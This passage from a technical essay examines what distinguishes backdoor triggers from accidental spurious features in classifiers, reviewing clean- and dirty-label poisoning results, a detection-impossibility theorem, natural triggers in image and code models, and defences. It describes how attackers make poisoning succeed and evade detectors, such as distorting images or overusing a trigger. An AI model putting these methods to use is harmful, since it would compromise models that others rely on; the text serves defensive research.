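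The label-conflict view fits this result only if it is weakened to say that label conflict forces a network to use the feature, and that without conflict the network may or may not use it. Anders and colleagues come close to this weaker view in places, since they say that a one-class artifact is "in theory" unnecessary for a correct prediction. They also show with a small example how an unnecessary feature can still influence a classifier. They trained a logistic classifier on two groups of points that a straight line could separate, then shifted some points of one group sideways and retrained it. The new line still separated the groups perfectly, but it had tilted towards the shift.

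### Colour comes before shape

The most likely reason for the takeover is timing. At the start of training, the network can't yet recognise digits by their shape, so every blue image is in the third row of the table above, with a pull of 0.5, whether its label is right or wrong. The 55-fold difference appears only once the network has learned shapes. If it learns the colour first, the colour weight can become large before there is any shape evidence to make it redundant.

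Networks do seem to learn colour first. Li, Gai and Zhang (2026), in *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective*, tracked which features a network relied on during training on the two-class Colored MNIST. The network picked up colour quickly at first, and the digit's shape became dominant only later.

Scimeca, Oh and colleagues (2021), in *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?*, trained networks on simple drawn shapes in which colour, shape, size and orientation all predicted the label perfectly, and then tested them on images where these cues disagreed. Three different kinds of network all classified the images by colour nearly 100% of the time, across ten random starting points. When the researchers left colour out, the networks mostly relied on size. The researchers argue that networks favour colour because a rule about colour is simpler to describe than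 a rule about shape, and many more settings of a network's parameters produce simple rules than complicated ones.

A network can keep relying on a shortcut after long training, although a core feature is always right. Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023) showed in *Don't blame Dataset Shift!* that this can happen even in a linear model. They generated 1,000 training examples of 300 numbers each. One number was a core feature that always gave the right label, another was a shortcut that agreed with the label 90% of the time and was ten times larger in scale, and the other 298 were noise. The trained model classified every training example correctly. On test data in which the shortcut agreed with the label only 10% of the time, it was right less than 40% of the time, which is worse than guessing. More training did not help, even after 50,000 passes through the data.

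This happens because log-loss training on such data tends towards the solution that separates the classes with the smallest weights overall. The shortcut was a large feature, so the model could use it for most examples with only a small weight, and it memorised noise to handle the exceptions. The core feature would have fitted every example, but it needed a larger weight.

In the logistic model of blue digits, making the colour input ten times larger makes the colour's contribution to the log-odds grow 100 times as fast, because each step changes the weight by ten times as much and each unit of weight adds ten times as much log-odds. With the larger input, a blue zero raises that contribution at an initial rate of about 1.8, compared with 0.98 for a blue 3 with a false label and an ordinary colour input. A redundant feature that is very easy to detect can therefore be learned faster than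 a less conspicuous one that appears with conflicting labels. This may be why colouring whole digits had such a large effect while a small patch on correctly labelled photographs had so little.

This reply has limits. The shortcut in Puli and colleagues' data was present in every example, whereas the artifact colours appeared in only about 2% of the training images. In the experiment by Li and colleagues, colour's early advantage did not last. They also found that training on smaller batches, which makes the steps noisier, reduced reliance on the shortcut. In the usual Colored MNIST recipe, however, some images contradict the colour rule, and the errors on them push the network away from it. A one-class set contains no such images. The network will still learn shape, because most zeros are white, but little pushes it to unlearn the colour.

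### Clean-label attacks as the hard case

Plain clean-label attacks test this view most directly, because in them an attacker deliberately plants an artifact in one class. An attacker who put blue on 180 correctly labelled zeros would produce the one-class set. If triggers work because of label conflict, such an attack should mostly fail.

In experiments by Turner and colleagues, about 75 marked images out of 50,000 were enough for a reliable backdoor on CIFAR-10 when the labels were changed. With correct labels, even 1,250 marked images were not enough for nine of the ten classes, and the attack was ineffective below 300. This is better evidence for the label-conflict view than the spectral-signature experiment, because the correctly labelled images worked less well even in larger numbers. Kirci and Gursoy (2025), in *Strategic Sample Selection for Improved Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks in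 Text Classification*, describe the same difficulty for text, where the content of the marked example already fits its label.

Turner and colleagues overcame the problem by slightly distorting the images, and their results also support the idea behind the view, while showing that a wrong label is not essential. With only 75 distorted images, the attack succeeded more than half of the time for half of the classes. Distorting an image moves it from the first row of the table above to a lower one, because the network can no longer easily read its core features. A zero that the model can barely read has 15 times as much effect on the colour weight as a clear zero, though both are labelled correctly.

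Turner and colleagues checked this explanation by tracking the loss on the distorted images during training. With the patch, the loss was as low as on clean images or lower. Without it, the loss stayed high throughout, so the network had never learned to classify these images by their content. When they used random noise instead of the distortions, a little noise made the attack stronger, but a lot made it weaker. They suggest that very noisy images have no clear features left, so the network never has to learn to follow the patch over strong features of another class, as it must when someone puts the patch on an ordinary photograph. More generally, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues found in *Wicked Oddities* (2025) that networks learn a trigger more readily when it is on images that are hard to learn.

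The deciding factor is therefore whether the network can predict the training label from the core features at the point in training when it processes the image. A false label, which a human checker would recognise as a conflict, is the surest way to prevent this, but it is only the extreme case.

Khaddaj and colleagues ran both kinds of attack on CIFAR-10, which allows a side-by-side comparison. All four runs in this table have a stated poisoning rate of 5%. The last column gives the poisoned accuracy after they used spectral signatures to remove suspicious images and retrained.

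| Attack | Clean accuracy | Poisoned accuracy | Attack success rate | Poisoned accuracy after spectral signatures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dirty-label, one run | 86.7% | 12.9% | 96.4% | 13.6% |
| Dirty-label, another run | 86.2% | 10.7% | 99.2% | 13.3% |
| Clean-label with distorted images | 87.1% | 41.9% | 58.6% | 85.6% |
| Plain clean-label | 86.9% | 71.7% | 26.1% | 82.7% |

A poisoned accuracy of 10% would mean that every marked image went to the target class, so the dirty-label triggers had almost complete control. The plain clean-label trigger lowered the network's accuracy by about 15 points. Distorted images fell in between, which is the order the label-conflict view predicts.

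The sizes of the gaps are less reliable. Khaddaj and colleagues used different triggers across their runs, from a single black pixel to a set of three patterns, and they randomly masked parts of the training images only in the dirty-label runs. The 5% may also not mean the same number of images in each row. Another plain clean-label run had a stated rate of 10%, which would be 5,000 images, an entire class, if it referred to all of CIFAR-10. When Turner and colleagues marked an entire class, the network misclassified that class whenever the mark was missing. Khaddaj and colleagues' network kept a clean accuracy of 87%, which suggests that the clean-label rates refer to the target class alone. In that case, the 5% plain clean-label run had 250 marked images, compared with 2,500 in the dirty-label runs.

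The last column also complicates the earlier result on spectral signatures. Anders and colleagues found that the method picked out relabelled images perfectly and correctly labelled ones hardly at all. Here it worked best when the labels were correct. It almost completely removed the backdoor made with distorted images and partly removed the plain clean-label one, but it left both dirty-label backdoors nearly intact. One possible reason is that a dirty-label backdoor needs so few images. If about 75 are enough, a defence that finds most of 2,500 can still leave a working trigger behind. The method's success or failure is not a reliable sign of whether the labels conflict.

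A backdoor can also be strong without a false label or a distorted image. *Checkerboard* (2026) describes the same competition between a clean-label trigger and the target class's own features, and reports that a model can still learn a fixed pattern from a small number of marked images if the pattern is distinctive enough.

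## The view that a trigger is only another feature

If an attacker can build a working backdoor from correctly labelled images, a false label can't be what makes a feature a trigger. Khaddaj and colleagues go further and argue that nothing in the data distinguishes a trigger from an ordinary feature such as fur or whiskers. They say a defender can identify a trigger only by making assumptions about natural data or about attackers.

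### Hats, tennis balls and antlers

Their first demonstration is a deliberate attack that leaves little trace. They generated pictures of hats with a rendering tool and pasted them onto varying numbers of cat images in ImageNet, without changing any labels. The resulting model's most common prediction for images with hats was "cat". The altered images are at least somewhat realistic, and the researchers suggest that more careful editing could make them look untouched even to a person.

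The second demonstration uses unmodified training data. Most images in ImageNet's tennis ball class contain a small yellow ball. Khaddaj and colleagues found that a small yellow circle laid over images from other classes was a reliable trigger for "tennis ball". They take a third example from earlier work on CIFAR-10, where adding antlers to images from other classes made models more likely to predict "deer". In both cases, an attacker who knows the pattern can push the model towards a chosen class even though nobody tampered with the dataset.

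The argument that connects these examples has five steps:

1. Classical methods for resisting data poisoning assume that the clean data have a known statistical shape, often something close to a bell curve. They treat an example as suspicious if that shape makes it unlikely.
2. Nobody has a formal description of how photographs are distributed, so image datasets offer no such standard.
3. An attacker can choose a trigger that already occurs in natural images and keep the labels right, as with the hats. A trigger therefore need not look unusual.
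4. A feature that nobody planted can give an attacker control over predictions, as with the tennis ball. Such control is therefore no proof of tampering.
5. Any method that removes triggers and spares natural features must rely on some further assumption.

### A demonstration and a theorem

This argument rests on examples. The hats show that a trigger can pass for a natural feature, and the tennis ball shows that a natural feature can serve as a trigger, but neither shows that most triggers are like this. The bright corner pixel that Gu and colleagues added to MNIST digits never occurs in the original images, so a simple check of that corner would find it. Khaddaj and colleagues call triggers "fundamentally indistinguishable" from natural features unless one makes strong assumptions, but they do not prove that telling them apart is impossible without such assumptions.

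Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues (2024), in *On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem*, did prove one. Let $P_0$ be the distribution of clean training examples, labels included, and $P_b$ the distribution of poisoned ones. The attacker poisons a share $\gamma$ of the data, so a backdoored dataset comes from the mixture

$$P_1 = \gamma P_b + (1-\gamma)P_0.$$

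A detector has to decide whether a dataset came from $P_0$ or $P_1$, which are equally likely. Its risk $\alpha$ is the probability that it decides wrongly, so random guessing has a risk of 0.5. The theorem assumes a well-informed detector that sees both the training data and the trained model and knows $P_0$ exactly, but does not know $P_b$. It also requires the attacker's $P_b$ to differ from $P_0$ by at least $1-\beta$ in total variation distance, which ranges from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no examples in common.

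Even then, if there are infinitely many possible examples, no detector can guarantee a risk below 0.5 against every attacker. If the number of possible examples is a finite $|\mathcal{X}|$, guaranteeing a risk of $\alpha$ takes a training set of at least

$$N_{\min} = \sqrt{L\,(\beta|\mathcal{X}|-1) + \tfrac{1}{4}L^2}\; -\; \tfrac{1}{2}L, \qquad\text{where } L = \log\frac{1}{2\alpha}.$$

An MNIST image has 784 pixels with 256 possible shades each, so there are about $10^{1888}$ possible images. With $\beta = 0.01$ and a risk of 10%, the bound is more than $10^{940}$ training images, but MNIST has 60,000. Pichler and colleagues calculated the bound for several popular datasets and found universal detection feasible only for the smallest tables of categorical data.

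The square root in the formula comes from the same arithmetic as the birthday problem. Suppose that all possible images are equally likely in the clean data, and that the attacker secretly picks 1% of them at random and draws every poisoned image from that 1%. The attacker's distribution is then at distance 0.99 from the clean one. But a detector that doesn't know which images were picked can only notice the difference if images repeat more often than chance predicts, and there are so many possible images that repeats practically never happen.

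The theorem covers the worst case. For every detector, some combination of clean data and attack defeats it, but that combination may look nothing like a real photograph collection. Pichler and colleagues point out that detection can still work in specific scenarios if the method includes some knowledge of the adversary, stated or not. The bound also disappears when poisoned and clean examples never coincide ($\beta = 0$). The bright corner pixel on MNIST meets this condition, but a hat on a cat doesn't, since a clean collection could contain the same picture. The theorem therefore supports the fifth step of the argument, that some assumption is unavoidable, but doesn't show how many real triggers are hard to find.

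### Four assumptions behind existing defences

Khaddaj and colleagues went through the existing defences to identify what each one assumes, and sorted the assumptions into four kinds.

Some defences, including the spectral signatures method that Anders and colleagues used on their patched aeroplanes, assume that poisoned and clean images are separated in a network's internal representations. An attacker who knows that the defender will check for this separation can design an attack that avoids it.

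Others assume something about the trigger, usually that it is small. Neural Cleanse, a widely used scanner, searches for a small pattern that moves any input into a given class, and treats the model as backdoored if it finds one. This kind of search misses the hat because the hat isn't a small perturbation. The assumption also fails because natural features can be small. *EX-RAY* (Liu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) describes an ordinary ImageNet model that classified 78% of hummingbird photographs as juncos when a patch of 25 by 25 pixels showing a junco's eyes and beak was placed in the corner.

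They found the same problem in TrojAI, a competition run by the US research agency IARPA in which entrants have to tell backdoored models from clean ones. In its second round, the planted polygon triggers ranged from 85 to 3,200 pixels. A scanner that allowed for triggers of up to 3,200 pixels wrongly flagged more than 400 of the 552 clean models. One clean model had two classes of traffic sign that were both blue octagons and differed only in the small symbol at the centre, so a tiny patch resembling that symbol was enough to make the model classify one as the other.

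A third group of defences assumes that training on poisoned examples does not improve a model's accuracy on clean ones. This is close to assuming label conflict, since a frog labelled "aeroplane" does not help a network recognise aeroplanes. The assumption can fail for clean-label attacks, because a patched aeroplane with the right label is still a useful example of an aeroplane. Khaddaj and colleagues tested one such defence, Inverse Self-Paced Learning, on eight CIFAR-10 attacks. The table gives the poisoned accuracy before and after the defence. Networks reached about 87% accuracy on clean images.

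| Attack | Runs | No defence | After the defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dirty-label | 4 | 10.7% to 49.6% | 85.2% to 86.2% |
| Clean-label with distorted images | 2 | 41.9% and 75.6% | 86.1% and 85.9% |
| Plain clean-label | 2 | 52.1% and 71.7% | 71.3% and 82.3% |

The defence removed almost all of the attack's effect in every dirty-label run. It worked equally well against the clean-label attacks with distorted images, although Khaddaj and colleagues identify these as the attacks that can evade it. Only the plain clean-label attacks, which most resemble an accidental one-class artifact, kept part of their effect.

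The last assumption is that, in the clean data, each feature a classifier needs occurs in more examples than the attacker can alter. If so, a defender can split the training set into, say, 250 parts, train a separate model on each and let the models vote. Ten poisoned images can then change at most ten votes, so any decision with a lead of more than 20 votes is safe whatever the trigger looks like. But many useful features are rare. A dog breed with 30 photographs would be missing from most of the 250 parts, and few of the models would learn to recognise it. Khaddaj and colleagues report that such methods can guarantee protection against only a limited number of poisoned examples while keeping competitive accuracy.

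Since they regard some assumption as unavoidable, they propose one of their own, that the trigger is the strongest feature in the dataset.

### Backdoors that nobody planted

The tennis ball could be an oddity of one class, so it matters how common such features are. Researchers have looked for these features, which they call natural backdoors, in several kinds of model.

*Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) reports a test of where these vulnerabilities come from. The researchers used 100 images to construct triggers that worked on three ordinary ImageNet networks of different designs, then tried them on other networks trained on the same data. The triggers still worked, although one type did slightly less well on three of the networks. The researchers suspect that all these networks learn similar low-level spurious features from the dataset.

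That evidence is indirect, because the search used trained networks and may have found weaknesses that networks share for some other reason. Mandal, Reddy and Malatynski (2026), in *Statistical Adversaries*, avoided this by starting from the dataset. They looked in ImageNet for patterns strongly linked to particular labels and used statistical controls to discard links that could be due to chance. They then added the remaining patterns to images, without tuning them against any model. The patterns shifted predictions towards the expected classes more precisely than generic image corruption did, and the effect carried over between network designs. The effect seems weaker than a planted trigger's, though. According to a DocShare summary of the paper, the patterns moved the target class up the model's ranking but did not consistently put it first.

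Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Securing Code Understanding*, ran the broadest search, which covered language models that process program code. Across 44 combinations of model, task and target answer, they looked for variable or function names that would change a model's output when substituted into clean code. For example, a code-search model ranked an insecure snippet sixth for the query "Read credentials from file". When they renamed the variable `path` to `filename`, the snippet rose to second.

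On defect detection, where the model decides whether code contains a vulnerability, success rates ranged from 3% to 74%. On writing summaries and repairing code, they were below 10% in 28 of 32 cases. The high rates need some caution, because the three models that detected defects were right only 60% to 66% of the time on a question with two possible answers. Predictions that uncertain may be easy to flip with any change the model is sensitive to.

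Chen and colleagues traced part of the effect to the training data. They measured how unusually often each word appears with the target answer. The triggers they examined for code search and summarisation each contained at least one word strongly skewed towards that answer, and removing that word weakened the trigger much more than removing a different word. When they took `filename` out of the trigger `align_FN_loads_sam_filename`, the marked snippets moved from an average of 31% of the way down the results to 41%. Changing seven training settings one at a time barely affected a trigger for defect detection.

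However, the five most skewed words worked only slightly better than five random ones. A strong trigger needed a particular combination, which the researchers found by optimising against a model. One trigger for defect detection was `Token_word_TYPE_Operation_Choice`. "Choice" appears nowhere in that task's dataset, and "Token" appears in two examples. The model can't have learned to link this exact name to a label from data that doesn't contain it, so at least some of these triggers depend heavily on the search. Mandal and colleagues' patterns, which come from the dataset alone, are better evidence that ordinary data contain triggers.

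In *Finding Naturally Occurring Physical Backdoors in Image Datasets*, Wenger, Bhattacharjee and colleagues (2022) looked for existing photographs of real objects that could serve as triggers, to avoid taking thousands of pictures themselves. This differs from the evidence above, although the title suggests something similar. They built a graph of the objects in a dataset, linking two objects by the number of photographs that showed both, and picked triggers that often appeared with many other objects. In Open Images, a large collection whose labels list every object in each photograph, jeans were one such trigger because they appear alongside guitars, motorcycles and skateboards. For each trigger they chose classes that seldom appear together, so that the classifier would not confuse them.

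Wenger and colleagues then relabelled the photographs that showed a trigger object next to a guitar or a motorcycle, giving them all one target label. These made up 20% of the training images. The resulting networks classified 72% of clean images correctly and gave the target label to 68% of images that contained the trigger. For networks without a backdoor, the figures were 79% and 0%. The objects were natural, but the control over predictions came from the relabelling, which makes this a dirty-label attack. Wenger and colleagues show that a trigger can be an everyday object that already occurs in the photographs, as Khaddaj and colleagues argue, but not that such objects act as backdoors when the labels are left alone.

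Whether a natural trigger is a spurious feature also depends on the example. A yellow ball is relevant to recognising tennis balls, antlers to recognising deer, and a beak to recognising juncos. When someone pastes one of these onto another picture, the picture then contains evidence for the second class. Liu and colleagues regard such natural triggers as inevitable, because if someone covers 80% of an image with a picture from another class, a model will very probably name the other class. The copyright tag on the horse photographs suits Khaddaj and colleagues' purpose better than the examples they chose. It has nothing to do with horses and nobody planted it to deceive a classifier, yet it worked like a trigger when added to the picture of the sports car.

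### Triggers as a result of distorted sampling

*Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* expresses the same view in formal terms. The survey starts from a set of features, some of which serve as inputs, $F_{\text{input}}$, and some as targets, $F_{\text{target}}$. People who set the task regard a subset of the inputs, $F_{\text{relevant}}$, as the right basis for an answer. A function $c(f_i, f_j)$ measures how strongly two features go together, from 0 to 1. The correlation is spurious if

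$$f_i \in F_{\text{input}} \setminus F_{\text{relevant}} \quad\text{and}\quad f_j \in F_{\text{target}}.$$

The survey then distinguishes the true distribution of things in the world, $P_{\text{gt}}$, from the distorted distribution $P$ that produces a dataset. The link between waterbirds and water exists in $P_{\text{gt}}$, so the survey calls it world-induced. A photographer's signature that appears only on waterbird pictures is sampling-induced, because its link to waterbirds arises from the difference between $P$ and $P_{\text{gt}}$. A trigger is an extra input feature, $f_{\text{adv}}$, whose correlation with the target is also absent from $P_{\text{gt}}$ and enters through the sampling. In this scheme the signature and the trigger belong to the same category, and differ only in that an adversary distorted the sampling on purpose to introduce the trigger's correlation. Deliberately planting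 such a correlation isn't always harmful, since companies sometimes do it to watermark a model and prove that they own it.

The definition groups triggers with accidental artifacts partly because the function $c$ compares only two features at a time, whereas label conflict involves the artifact, the core features and the label together. In the coloured digits, with the Pearson coefficient as $c$, the correlation between blue and the label zero is 0.89 in the skewed-colour set, 0.41 in the one-class set and 0.37 in the backdoor set. These correlations do not reveal the false labels in the backdoor set, where the planted feature has the weakest correlation of the three.

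The definition also relies on $P_{\text{gt}}$, which nobody can observe. Without it, the survey's distinction between world-induced and sampling-induced correlations depends on where a feature came from, which the dataset alone can't show.

### What remains when the labels are right

Khaddaj and colleagues claim that detection needs assumptions, not that it is hopeless, so the practical weight of their argument depends on how often a useful assumption is true. The assumption of label conflict holds for every dirty-label attack. Label conflict also suggests tampering, because careless labelling would hardly ever give all 180 blue digits the same wrong label. Wenger and colleagues consider checking labels by hand unworkable at the scale of modern training data, but an automatic method could still find the conflict. The defence that recovered all four dirty-label runs above had no information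 about the triggers.

Liu and colleagues assume instead that a natural trigger consists of the features that already distinguish two classes. Their method looks for the smallest set of internal units that a network uses to tell, say, hummingbirds from juncos. It then finds the set that separates plain hummingbirds from hummingbirds with the suspected trigger. If the two sets largely overlap, the method treats the trigger as natural. This removed 78% to 100% of a leading scanner's false alarms, but raised the share of real backdoors that the scanner missed by up to 30 percentage points. The result contradicts the strongest reading of Khaddaj and colleagues' view, which is that nothing useful separates planted features from natural ones.

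However, the method sorts triggers by whether they are part of the difference between two classes, not by whether somebody planted them. A copyright tag is not part of the difference between a horse and a car. If the method compared the tag with a sample of untagged horses, it would probably report an injected backdoor, even though the tag got there by accident.

Chen and colleagues found a similar difference in code models when they compared triggers from two published attacks with natural triggers in clean models. Planted triggers moved an input's last-layer representation by an average distance of 7.8, compared with 2.8 for natural triggers. Inputs with planted triggers formed their own clusters, while those with natural triggers stayed mixed in with ordinary code. These differences hold for typical triggers, and an attacker could choose an atypical one.

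Assumptions about labels cannot show whether an artifact is accidental or planted if it appears only on correctly labelled examples. Suppose an archive scans 180 of its zeros on a machine that tints them blue, and an attacker colours the same 180 zeros the same blue in another copy of the dataset. The two datasets are identical in every pixel and label, and training on them from the same random starting point gives the same network, so no test of the data or the model can distinguish the accident from the attack. Trusted white digits would help a defender notice that blue zeros are unusual, but not whether a scanner or a person had made them blue. That requires information from outside the dataset, such as a record of who supplied the images and how they were processed.

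## The view that triggers differ in strength

The blue zeros example shows that an accident and an attack can produce identical data, but most accidental artifacts might behave differently from most triggers. One suggestion is that the difference is a matter of degree. On this view, a network learns a trigger the same way it learns a copyright tag, but needs fewer examples to learn the trigger, which then changes its output more. Khaddaj and colleagues turned this idea into a definition that experimenters can test.

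### Measuring strength

They define a feature as a yes-or-no property of an input, such as "contains a red square". The support of a feature $\phi$ is the set $\Phi(S)$ of examples in the training set $S$ that have it. In the backdoor set of digits, the support of blue is the 180 blue images. To find out what these images contribute, an experimenter can train many models on random subsets of the data and compare models whose subsets happened to contain different numbers of blue images. The output function of the feature is

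$$g_\phi(k) = \mathbb{E}_{z\sim\Phi(S)}\Big[\mathbb{E}_{S'}\big[f(z;S')\ \big|\ |\Phi(S')| = k,\ z\notin S'\big]\Big].$$

Here $z$ is an example with the feature, and $S'$ is a random training subset that contains exactly $k$ such examples but not $z$, so a model trained on $S'$ can't have memorised $z$. The margin $f(z;S')$ is the model's score for the training label of $z$ minus its highest score for any other class. For a blue 3 labelled zero, the margin measures how strongly the model favours zero over every other digit.

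The strength of the feature is the gain from one more example:

$$s_\phi(k) = g_\phi(k+1) - g_\phi(k).$$

One more photograph of a rare dog breed makes a model noticeably better at recognising that breed, so the breed is a strong feature, whereas another photograph with grass in it has very little effect on the model.

To illustrate the definition, Khaddaj and colleagues put a red square on a random 1% of the CIFAR-10 training images, changed the labels of those images to a single class, and trained 100,000 models on random halves of the data. The average margin on images with the square rose steadily with the number of such images in the training half, while the margin on clean images did not change.

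### The assumption that the trigger is the strongest feature

Suppose that $p$ images contain the trigger $\phi_p$ and that each model trains on a random share $\alpha$ of the data. Khaddaj and colleagues assume that there is some $\delta > 0$ for which

$$s_{\phi_p}(\alpha p) \ \ge\ \delta + s_\phi(\alpha p)$$

for every other feature $\phi$ that also occurs in $p$ images. In other words, one more triggered image changes the model more than one more image of any other feature that is equally common.

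They argue that a model trained on no triggered images should rarely give the attacker's label, so $g(0)$ is small. If the attack works, $g(p)$ is large, so $g$ must rise steeply somewhere between 0 and $p$. They add that if some other feature were stronger, it would make a better trigger than the planted one, and a defender would have no reason to remove the planted one first.

This reasoning doesn't establish the assumption, because it shows only that $g$ rises somewhere, and the assumption concerns the point $\alpha p$. The reasoning also doesn't cover plain clean-label attacks. If an attacker puts a patch on correctly labelled aeroplanes, a model that has never seen the patch can already classify most of them, so $g(0)$ is large. Ordinary features can also be strong by this definition, as the rare dog breed is. In a dataset with many small subgroups, one of them could easily be stronger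 than the trigger.

### Searching for the strongest feature

A defender doesn't know which feature to test, so Khaddaj and colleagues needed a way to search all of them at once. They used datamodels, a technique from earlier work that treats the effect of a training set as a sum of separate contributions. For each pair of examples, it estimates a weight $W_{zj}$, the amount by which including example $j$ in training changes the margin on example $z$. The strength of a feature that occurs in a group $G$ of $p$ images, out of $n$ in total, is then approximately

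$$\frac{1}{p}\sum_{z\in G}\Big(\frac{1}{p}\sum_{j\in G}W_{zj} \;-\; \frac{1}{n-p}\sum_{j\notin G}W_{zj}\Big).$$

Images that share a strong feature therefore raise one another's margins more than the rest of the dataset does. The defender can look for such a group without knowing what feature the images share.

Checking every possible group would take far too long, so the search starts from a random group and swaps images in and out as long as each swap increases the sum. Khaddaj and colleagues ran it 1,000 times for each of several group sizes and scored each image based on how often it ended up in the final group. They then removed the 10% of images with the highest scores and trained a new model on the rest.

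They tried this on their eight CIFAR-10 attacks, training 100,000 models for each. The table gives two AUC values for each attack, one from a calculation that used the list of poisoned images and one from the search, which did not use the list.

| Attack | Poisoning rate | AUC using the list | AUC of the search | Poisoned accuracy after removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dirty-label | 1.5% | 0.999 | 0.943 | 85.1% |
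| Dirty-label | 5% | 0.609 | 0.923 | 83.1% |
| Dirty-label | 1.5% | 0.980 | 0.744 | 84.1% |
| Dirty-label | 5% | 0.977 | 0.802 | 83.7% |
| Clean-label, distorted images | 1.5% | 0.999 | 0.934 | 83.7% |
| Clean-label, distorted images | 5% | 0.999 | 0.932 | 84.8% |
| Plain clean-label | 5% | 0.970 | 0.911 | 84.0% |
| Plain clean-label | 10% | 0.983 | 0.955 | 84.7% |

The AUCs computed with the list are at least 0.97 in seven of the eight runs, which Khaddaj and colleagues take as a sign that their assumption holds. The result shows that poisoned images respond to one another more than clean images do, but it doesn't compare the trigger with other features. The search is the better test because it had to find the poisoned images among all the possible groups. Its AUC was lower, between 0.74 and 0.96, but removing the high-scoring images stopped every attack.

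The defence also worked on the plain clean-label attacks, which Inverse Self-Paced Learning had only partly removed. It lowered accuracy on clean images by 1.6 to 3.3 percentage points. It removed a tenth of the images, but the attacker had altered at most 5% of the dataset in the dirty-label runs and probably far less in the others, so at least half of the removed images were clean. It would also remove a tenth of the images from a dataset without any trigger, because some group always scores highest.

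The 0.609 comes from a dirty-label run with about 2,500 poisoned images. A random half of the data contains about 1,250 of them, and the number rarely varies by more than 75 either way. In that range the margin had stopped rising, so one more poisoned image changed nothing and the measured strength was almost zero, although the trigger controlled nearly every prediction. When Khaddaj and colleagues trained on random 30% subsets instead, each with about 750 poisoned images, the strength was much higher and the AUC rose to 0.993. (The search result for this run in the table also uses the smaller subsets, and they removed 20% of the images instead of 10%.)

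An attacker can therefore make a trigger look weak by using it too often. The number of images is only part of the explanation, since the other 5% dirty-label run, which used a different trigger, gave 0.977 with random halves. The margin for that trigger was presumably still rising.

### A handful of correctly labelled images

Yang, Chou and Chaudhuri (2022), in *Understanding Rare Spurious Correlations in Neural Networks*, measured how few examples a network needs to learn a spurious correlation when all the labels are right. They used MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST, a set of 60,000 small pictures of clothing. As in the one-class set, they chose one class from each dataset, such as the zeros in MNIST, and added a fixed pattern to some of its training images. They varied the number of marked images from 0 to 5,000, or to 1,000 on CIFAR-10.

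Of their seven patterns, three were small shapes and three were fixed fields of random noise, at different brightness levels, that covered the whole image. The seventh resembled a handwritten 1 and went onto images of zeros. To measure what a network $f$ had learned, they took each test image $x$ and compared the probability of the marked class $c$ with and without the pattern. The spurious score is the share of test images for which

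$$f_c(x \text{ with the pattern}) - f_c(x) > \epsilon,$$

where $\epsilon$ is one divided by the number of classes. With ten classes, an image counts if the pattern raises the probability by more than 10 percentage points.

With the brightest noise pattern, one to three marked images were enough to raise the score significantly on all three datasets, each of which has at least 50,000 training images. Yang and colleagues repeated the measurement with five networks per setting and with two target classes. The networks also learned the pattern that looked like a 1, although it overlapped with the digit. On CIFAR-10, the networks learned the pattern even though the training procedure randomly shifted the images, which changed the pattern's position.

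This counts against Anders and colleagues' claim that redundancy gives a one-class artifact much less influence than a trigger. If redundancy made a feature hard to learn, three images out of 60,000 should have had no effect.

The spurious score is a weak test, though, because a test image can count towards it even if the network still classifies the image correctly. Yang and colleagues also added the pattern to test images from the other classes and measured accuracy, which started to fall noticeably only with around 10 to 100 marked training images. Part of this drop did not come from the training data, since the brightest noise also lowered the accuracy of networks trained without it. Accuracy on ordinary test images barely changed.

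Noise spread over the whole image generally produced higher scores than small shapes did, which fits the earlier contrast between whole coloured digits and small corner patches.

Yang and colleagues repeated the test with natural features in NICO++, a collection of photographs of 60 kinds of object in six contexts, such as grass, water and autumn. They removed one context from the training data, then put back a few photographs of one kind of object in that context, for example aeroplanes in autumn. They then counted how often the network answered "aeroplane" for test photographs of other objects in autumn. Ten photographs made a significant difference in five of nine trials, so that number was enough for some natural contexts but not others.

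### Why the label changes the size of the effect

Yang and colleagues explain the sudden onset with a linear model of two classes, whose labels are $-1$ and $+1$. The core feature averages $-a$ in one class and $+a$ in the other, with noise of variance $\sigma^2$. A share $\gamma$ of the positive class also carries a pattern whose squared size is $S$ times the variance of the noise in the same pixels. They fit the model by least squares and ask how far the pattern shifts its output. When $\gamma$ is small, the answer is approximately

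$$\text{shift} \approx \frac{\sigma^2}{a^2+\sigma^2}\cdot\frac{r}{1+r}, \qquad r = \frac{\gamma S}{2}.$$

The fraction with $r$ describes how quickly the model learns the pattern as marked examples are added. It reaches one half when $\gamma = 2/S$, which is a tiny share if the pattern stands out clearly from the noise. The other fraction is the maximum size of the effect. If the core feature has no noise, this maximum is zero and the model ignores the pattern.

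The same calculation also works for a dirty-label attack, in which the marked examples have the core feature of the negative class and the label $+1$. The learning fraction stays the same and the ceiling becomes

$$\frac{2a^2+\sigma^2}{a^2+\sigma^2}.$$

Suppose $a = 1$, $\sigma^2 = 0.25$ and $S = 10{,}000$, and the positive class has 6,000 training images, about as many as MNIST has for each digit. The model's average output for the negative class is then $-0.8$, so a shift of more than 0.8 makes it classify an average negative example as positive.

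| Marked images | Share of the full effect | Shift with correct labels | Shift with changed labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45% | 0.09 | 0.82 |
| 3 | 71% | 0.14 | 1.29 |
| 10 | 89% | 0.18 | 1.61 |
| 100 | 99% | 0.20 | 1.78 |

In this model, the number of examples needed depends on how clearly the pattern stands out, and the size of the effect depends on whether the labels conflict. This fits the one to three images in Yang and colleagues' experiments. It also agrees with part of the label-conflict view, because a redundant pattern never moves the output far enough to change the average answer. Real networks don't always stay within this limit, as the coloured digits showed. The model misses this because a least-squares fit finds the best weights directly, so it has no early phase in which colour can take over.

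The model also suggests two ways to weaken the pattern. Adding random noise to the inputs lowers $S$. Weight decay, which penalises large weights during training, makes a network less likely to rely on a feature found in only a few examples. In Yang and colleagues' experiments with real networks, both methods, at the right setting, lowered the spurious score and raised accuracy on marked images, with little loss on ordinary ones. Neither removed the effect completely. Gradient clipping, which limits the size of each training step, didn't help without also reducing accuracy on ordinary images.

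### How rare the exceptions have to be

In each of these datasets, all the marked images had the same label. Accidental correlations usually have exceptions, such as waterbirds on land. The number of exceptions needed to stop a model from using a feature is another sign of the feature's strength.

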